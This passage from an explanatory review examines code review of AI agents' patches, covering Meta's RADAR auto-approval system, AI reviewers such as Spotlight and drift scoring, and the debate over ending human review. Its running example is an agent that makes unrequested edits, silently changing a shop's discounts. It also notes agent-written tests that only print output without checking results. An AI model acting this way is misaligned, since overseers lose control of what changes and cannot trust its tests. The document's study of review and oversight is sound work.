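### An experiment that would separate the two views

The most direct test would compare the same solution with and without its extra edits. Researchers would collect agent patches that solve their tasks and make a second version of each, removing only the unrequested edits. They would not ask a model to try again with fewer edits, because it might also fix the bug in a different way. They would run both versions through tests the agent never saw, covering the requested change and the existing behaviour around it. Maintainers would review one version or the other without knowing which they had.

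If minimality is a safeguard, the trimmed versions should pass more of the hidden tests, even without a reviewer. If it is mainly a convenience, both versions should pass equally often, but maintainers should review the trimmed ones faster or find more of their defects. If the extra edits often remove deeper faults, the trimmed versions should pass fewer tests. The hidden tests would also provide a measured number of defects per unrequested line to replace the invented one in the two-term model of escaped defects.

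Existing studies each use part of this design. Zhu and colleagues gave models the same tasks with and without an instruction to preserve code, but the models wrote a new repair each time. METR had maintainers review code blind, but had no trimmed versions to compare. Goel and colleagues removed individual blocks, but judged the result mainly by tests that the full patch had already passed, so removing a block could not improve the score.

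The experiment would need roughly 1,500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3-point rise in the pass rate from trimming, the gain that Zhu and colleagues found. This assumes that the two versions get different results on 10% of tasks. By comparison, METR's maintainers covered 95 tasks. To test restructuring fairly, researchers would also have to assign a second task that builds on each version, such as adding orders by email to both versions of the lamp shop, and count the bugs in the resulting code.

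## Review that does not depend on a person reading every line

When reviewers can't keep up, a company can ask for less code or let software approve some of it. As its volume of code grew, Meta built a system that reviews and merges some diffs without waiting for a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a year, the average diff merged by a person grew by 105.9% in significant lines of code, and the number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the rise in diffs. If both increases apply to the same code, each developer was submitting about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier.

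The share of diffs that got a review within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Meta's reviewers had to deal with much longer diffs as well as more of them, unlike reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

### How RADAR approves a diff

The system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), runs each diff through a series of checks. A diff that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer.

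RADAR first sorts diffs by author and source. The source can be a person or an automated tool. A deterministic codemod is a program that makes one fixed transformation everywhere, such as replacing an old function call with a new one. In an AI-generated codemod, a language model writes each change, so the results vary. A runbook is a prepared prompt for an agent called RACER, which does chores such as removing dead code and fixing broken tests. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 diffs a week, and people had revised about 40% of them before they were merged.

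Each source has its own eligibility rules. A runbook must have had no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people over the past 60 days. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 diffs. Human authors need a suitable role or enough experience, and they must belong to an on-call rotation so that someone is responsible for the code when it fails. RADAR excludes open-source code and code subject to financial reporting law, whoever wrote it.

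The next check is the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta sets the score's thresholds as percentiles, so at P5 only the 5% of diffs with the lowest risk can continue, and at P50 the lower-risk half can. The table gives the usual settings, which each part of the company can change. One organization effectively switches the score off for automated tools and relies on the language model.

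| Source of the diff | What Meta checks in advance | Risk threshold | Does a language model read each diff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | The transformation itself | None | No |
| AI-generated codemod | The tool's configuration | P20 | Yes |
| RACER runbook | Its record over 60 days | P50 if on an approved list, otherwise P20 | Yes |
| Person | The author's role, experience and on-call duty | P5 | Yes |

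The threshold is stricter for people than for automated tools, perhaps because a runbook repeats one kind of task and has a record to check.

A language model then reads the change for signs of safety, such as formatting, new tests, dead-code removal or refactoring that doesn't change behaviour, and signs of risk, such as logic errors, security holes or large structural changes. Any sign of risk sends the diff to a person. The model can approve the diff only if it places every change in a safe category and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues write that it can also approve functional changes it judges correct and low-risk, so the safe categories are apparently broader than those listed.

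Fixed automated checks complete the process. The usual builds and tests must give acceptable results, but the paper describes little else about these checks. An approved diff from an automated tool merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose diff passes can merge it at once and have a colleague review it later. If the diff also meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review.

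In the online shop, such a system would have to determine whether the agent's rewrite of the loyalty function was a safe refactoring, meaning that it left every discount unchanged. The language model would therefore have to detect that customers of exactly five years now get 10 percent off. If it missed this and the diff passed the other checks, the owner might never see the new rule.

### Low-risk diffs have fewer incidents anyway

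By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720. The diffs it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. These differences are far too large to be chance, but they don't show that RADAR reviews better than people, because it selects diffs that were already unlikely to cause trouble.

The risk score alone could produce much of the gap. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The unflagged 90% then cause the other 40%, so their incident rate per diff is about one fourteenth that of flagged diffs, even if both groups get identical reviews. RADAR also filters by author, file and type of change, so a ratio of one fiftieth would be possible even if its language model never caught a bug.

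The published revert and incident rates may be too low for the diffs RADAR merged, because they cover every diff it reviewed and it merged only 62% of them. The others went to people or may never have merged, and an unmerged diff can't cause an incident. If all the reverts and incidents came from the diffs RADAR merged, the rates for those diffs would be 1.6 times as high as published, or about half the revert rate and one thirty-first of the incident rate of other diffs. That would still be a good record for low-risk changes.

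Domain experts examined the incidents and judged that human review would not have caught any of them. This is some evidence that Meta lost little by skipping human review, although the paper doesn't explain how the experts decided. A better test would be to send a random half of the diffs that RADAR would approve to human reviewers as well, then compare what happens afterwards in the two groups.

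Meta also relaxed one risk threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let RADAR approve more diffs without making them less safe. But they don't give the earlier approval rate, and their revert and incident rates combine diffs from before and after the change.

The paper reports that the median time to close a diff was "over 330%" lower with RADAR than with human review. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the researchers may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 3.3 times as long (a reduction of about 70%) or 4.3 times as long (about 77%). The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%, which is easier to interpret but also compares different kinds of diffs.

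### Does size matter to a machine reviewer?

A language model can read 500 lines in seconds and doesn't get bored. If it found the same share of defects in diffs of any length, unrequested edits would do less harm to review.

RADAR's language model estimates how hard a diff is to review, and diffs that score 4 or more for complexity go to a person. Its listed rules include no maximum number of lines, and it can approve a large but trivial refactor that simpler checks would have flagged. Meta therefore treats difficulty as a better guide than length. But Adams and colleagues don't report how many defects the model finds in diffs of different sizes, so their results can't show whether it reviews long diffs as reliably as short ones.

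Unrequested edits can still add review work in a system like this, because one risky change disqualifies the whole diff from automatic merging. If an agent adds a doubtful rewrite to a simple fix that might have merged on its own, a person has to review both.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) measured performance by diff size. They gave five language models 150 diffs and scored the models by F1, which combines the share of reported bugs that are real with the share of real bugs that the model reports, and has a maximum of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model overall, scored 0.657 on diffs under 10 lines, 0.800 on those of 10 to 50 lines, 0.070 on those of 50 to 150 lines, and 0.043 on longer ones.

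The drop in score on larger diffs could come from their size, which the paper calls the "dominant predictor", or from the difference between artificial and real code. The researchers made 100 of the diffs by putting familiar bugs, such as off-by-one errors, into short templates, and none of these was longer than 40 lines. The other 50 were real bug fixes from projects such as React and Flask, and they included all 48 diffs above 50 lines. Among those 48, the score fell only from 0.070 to 0.043, and the longest group had just 14 diffs.

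The scoring of the real diffs is also doubtful. Kumar and colleagues treated each block that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. Longer fixes have more such blocks, so a model had to report more "bugs" to get the same score. Some of the blocks may also have been tidying. Kumar and colleagues don't mention reversing the fixes before showing them to the models. If they didn't, the models were looking for bugs that the diffs had already repaired.

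Haiku did much better on another set of 50 real pull requests, for which people had selected the comments a good review should contain. It found 41.2% of the problems in those comments, with an F1 of 0.364, compared with 0.066 on the researchers' own real diffs. So real code alone does not push the score close to zero. The experiment doesn't establish how steeply detection falls with size, and the models it used are small or fairly old. The researchers, who ran it as part of a project to develop a review tool, recommend splitting large diffs before a model reads them.

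In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) tested an AI reviewer called Spotlight on AI-assisted diffs at Meta. Spotlight picks out the parts of a diff that most need a person's attention. In 208 diffs where human reviewers had found a real problem, at least one of Spotlight's top five findings pointed to the right place in 9.8% of cases, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. Both figures may understate the tools' abilities, because a real bug that the human reviewers had missed counted as a wrong answer, but Spotlight still missed the known problems in about nine out of ten of these diffs.

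Some defects are hard for a model to find for reasons other than length. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tested models on reviews with several rounds of discussion and revision, reports that existing review tools struggle when the evidence for a defect emerges over those rounds. Even a short diff can depend on a decision the team made two versions earlier.

### When people read alongside a machine

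Review agents already comment on many pull requests on GitHub. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, concentrating on those where reviewers had commented without formally approving or requesting changes. Of the 281 with comments only from review agents, 45.20% merged, compared with 68.37% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. Authors or maintainers closed 34.88% of the agent-reviewed group without merging, compared with 21.60% of the human-reviewed group.

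Human comments may not be the reason more pull requests merged. A maintainer who wants a change is more likely to discuss it, while an unwanted change may get comments only from software that comments on everything. A low merge rate could also be a good result if the agents had found serious bugs.

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for an explanation in the comments on the 98 agent-reviewed pull requests that closed without merging. They searched for words about crashes, security, performance and similar problems, and checked the matches by hand. In 59 of the 98, no more than 30% of the comments were about such problems. The researchers conclude that noise contributed to the closures, but they didn't measure it in pull requests that merged, where it might have been just as common. More than a third of the 98 had comments from GitHub's security scanner, so the result isn't only about language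 models.

A study that Chowdhury and colleagues cite gives better evidence of noise. Developers in that study acted on 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from review agents. At Meta, Maddila and colleagues found that 30.8% of AI comments concerned best practices and documentation, compared with 7.2% of human comments. Only 2.0% of AI comments concerned security, compared with 19.1% of human comments. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the human sample contained only comments that had led to a change in the code, while the AI sample also included comments that authors had ignored.

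For oversight, it matters more whether people find more defects with AI comments than without them. Newman and colleagues describe the research on how AI affects review quality and speed as mixed. In their own survey, most users thought AI had improved their reviews, but these users had no less trouble keeping up.

AI comments could help by catching bugs that the reviewer misses, or do harm by drawing the reviewer's attention away from the rest of the diff. Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of defects alone, and the AI finds 30%, whether or not the reviewer also finds them. The reviewer misses 40% of the defects and the AI misses 70% of those, so together they miss 28% and find 72%. If the reviewer starts to rely on the AI and finds only 40%, together they find 58%, slightly less than the 60% the reviewer used to find alone.

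In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% of reviewers said they had used AI comments to understand a pull request or decide where to look, and 89% had checked whether the comments were valid. Checking a comment protects against a false alarm, but not against a bug the AI never mentioned. An experiment could measure how AI comments affect reviewers' ability to find such bugs. It would plant defects, make sure the AI's comments mention only some of them, and compare how many of the others reviewers find with and without the comments.

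### Splitting and ordering a diff

Teams can also have people keep reading the code but split a large task into successive pull requests, so that a reviewer has less to consider at once. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that unrelated work in a pull request can hide a critical change. In a small experiment, however, Di Biase and colleagues found that splitting a mixed change did not help reviewers detect more defects.

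Data on review comments give some support to splitting pull requests. Rahman and colleagues found in their study of file order that each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds of any one file getting a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file's odds of getting a comment are slightly less than half as high in a ten-file pull request as in a two-file one. But splitting doesn't reduce the total amount of code to review, and a file may also get no comment because nothing is wrong with it.

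Someone who reviews the pieces separately has to trust that they work together. Suppose the shop's agent changes the shipping rule in one pull request and the checkout page in the next. Each could look correct even if the two handle an order of exactly 50 euros differently. Dividing a diff before a language model reads it has the same weakness. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* notes that a reviewer can often comment on names from the diff alone but has to understand the whole change to find functional defects. Somebody could reduce this risk by reviewing the combined result at the end, but would have to read some code twice.

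Reordering the files keeps all the code in one diff but changes what reviewers see first. In an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% of 1,355 developers thought alphabetical order was the best way to review several files, and 63.9% worried that it might make them miss bugs. That worry is reasonable, because reviewers had found one planted bug less often when its file came last. But Baum and colleagues could not show that a better order helped.

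Reordering the changes requires little trust in the software if the reviewer still reads everything. A ranking such as Spotlight's requires more if the reviewer stops after the first five items, because the ranking then determines which lines nobody reads. Given how often Spotlight missed the known problems, its ranking is safer as a starting point than as a complete list of what to read.

### Summaries that look for unrequested edits

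Summaries can shorten the reading. Meta's Spotlight, part of a larger system called ARCTIC, is designed to find unrequested edits. ARCTIC first uses the conversation with the coding agent, related tasks and other documents, but not the code, to infer what the developer wanted. Separately, a language model turns the diff into a plain-language list of changes, without access to the author's summary. Another model compares this list with the developer's aims and gives a drift score from 0 (perfect alignment) to 100 (complete departure). Unrequested changes raise the score only if they are risky or clearly out of scope, so a useful extra check on an input may not raise it.

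Maddila and colleagues compared these scores with human judgments of 118 diffs in five categories, from perfect alignment to major drift. The system chose the same category as the person 64.4% of the time, and most of its errors were off by one category. It was good at recognizing diffs with no drift or a great deal of it, but poor at recognizing those in between. It identified only 7 of the 20 diffs that people had placed in the moderate category, which covers partly met requests and noticeable unwanted extras. A correct fix with one unwanted rewrite would probably belong in that category.

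Authors who saw the score reduced the drift in their next version by 5.76 points more than authors who did not. The researchers did not randomly assign authors to the groups, and those who chose the new interface may have been more careful anyway. The evidence is also borderline, with a *p*-value of 0.026 on a one-sided test and 0.063 on a second test.

Meta also used ARCTIC to let some authors review their own diffs. If the signals look good, the author confirms that the diff is correct and can merge it without a colleague reviewing it first. Maddila and colleagues report no defects traced to these diffs, but teams reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard diffs. They don't say how many diffs were self-reviewed, so the difference could come from very few reverts. Still, the nearly doubled revert rate is a reason for caution about the finding of no defects, especially since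 problems can take time to appear.

Anyone who reads a summary instead of the diff has to trust that it is accurate and leaves out nothing important. The summary "replaced the loyalty conditions with a table of rates" would accurately describe the shop's longer diff and reveal an unrequested edit, but it would not show that some customers now pay less. The owner could reject the rewrite based on this summary but could not conclude from it that the rewrite was harmless.

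### Checking behaviour instead of code

Tests let people examine what a program does without reading how it does it. The usual approach is to write down the expected result for each input. The shop could also run the old and new versions on the same inputs and list every difference. For the longer diff, the list would be short:

| Input | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 50 euros | 5 euros shipping | Free shipping |
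| Customer for 5 years | No discount | 10% discount |
| Customer for 10 years | 10% discount | 15% discount |

The owner asked for the shipping change and can see at once that the other two are extras. A renamed variable would not appear, because it doesn't change what the customer sees. A comparison like this stays short even if the agent rewrites 500 lines, as long as the behaviour hardly changes.

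The owner still has to trust that the inputs cover the important cases. If the table included only customers of 1, 3, 7 and 12 years, for example, it would show no change in the loyalty discount. Larger programs are harder to compare because they depend on databases, outside services and the order of events. A change can also leave every result the same but make the code slower, less secure or harder to maintain.

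Letting the agent write the tests saves work but makes them a less independent check on its code. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reviews a study of agents' attempts at SWE-bench tasks, in which the agents wrote tests about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones. Many of these tests printed what the program did without checking whether it was right, and asking for more or fewer tests made little difference to the outcome.

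Filtering can remove useless tests. Meta's TestGen-LLM generates tests and discards those that don't run, don't pass reliably or don't cover new code. In a trial at Instagram, 75% of its test cases built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. Engineers in wider trials accepted 73% of its recommendations. But a test can pass all these filters and still require the wrong result, such as the shop's unwanted discount.

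Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. He suggests matching the checks to the risk. A dangerous change would need several kinds of evidence, such as security scans, tests written by people and a trial release to a few users, while a documentation fix would need far less. RADAR works on a similar principle.

### Should human review end?

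Some organizations reject the compromise between human and automated review. StrongDM forbids human review, while OWASP and Debian require it. According to Newman and colleagues, OWASP and Debian justify their guidelines by citing security and the need for a person to take responsibility.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, gives the most developed argument for ending compulsory human review. He argues that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply, including finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge. In his view, human review of AI-written code gives only an appearance of safety, because agents produce more plausible code than people can examine, so the queue grows and approval becomes a formality. He adds that as agents find more defects, human reviewers have fewer left to find, but their time costs as much as before.

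His paper contains no new experiment. Its main evidence that agents are capable is that they solve most SWE-bench tasks, but writing a patch that passes tests is different from finding the fault in someone else's patch. Spotlight's results at Meta suggest that review can remain hard for a model even as its coding improves. The claim that human approval becomes a formality fits the rise in silent approvals at the customer-support company, but not the longer reviews at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study.

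The most useful number for this argument would be the share of defects that people still find after a good automated review. If it were close to zero, the time people spend reviewing routine changes would be hard to justify. Neither RADAR's results nor the merge rates on GitHub provide this number, because nobody counted the defects left in the code.

Monperrus accepts that a model reviewing code may overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing code. He proposes using several different models and approving a change only when all of them agree. Kumar and colleagues found that all five of their models missed every bug in 19 of 150 diffs, so different models can miss the same bugs. They also report that combining two models' findings caught a smaller share of bugs than one of those models caught alone. That is impossible if the combination keeps everything either model found, so this result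 is not good evidence against the proposal.

A shared misunderstanding of the request is harder to remove. In the shop, a customer with a 52-euro basket and a 10 percent loyalty discount pays 46.80 euros. Whether that order ships free depends on whether the 50-euro rule applies before or after the discount. The agents that write the code, review it and write the tests could all assume the same answer, but only the owner can say which is right. A person reading the code might never notice the question, but an agent could ask the owner directly. So a person doesn't always have to read every line to control what the software does.

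The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must be accountable. He and the defenders of compulsory review differ mainly over the many remaining changes, and over whether anyone can safely identify them in advance. Meta's risk score predicts mainly production incidents, so it could miss an unwanted loyalty discount, which might never cause one because the shop would keep running and customers would have no reason to complain.

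A rule that requires human approval doesn't ensure that the approver reads anything. It does give someone the power to refuse and makes that person answerable for the result. Whether this protects the software depends on how much time the reviewer has, and neither OWASP's nor Debian's requirement gives reviewers more time.

People also learn the code by reviewing it. One developer told Newman and colleagues that review was his "main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", which made him reluctant to let his review agent run without him. Monperrus expects agents to replace much of this learning with explanations on demand, but concedes that teams would lose some informal exchange. Having less to review could eventually weaken the reviews he wants to keep, because people who judge only the riskiest changes still need to know the code well, and they would have had less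 practice on ordinary changes.
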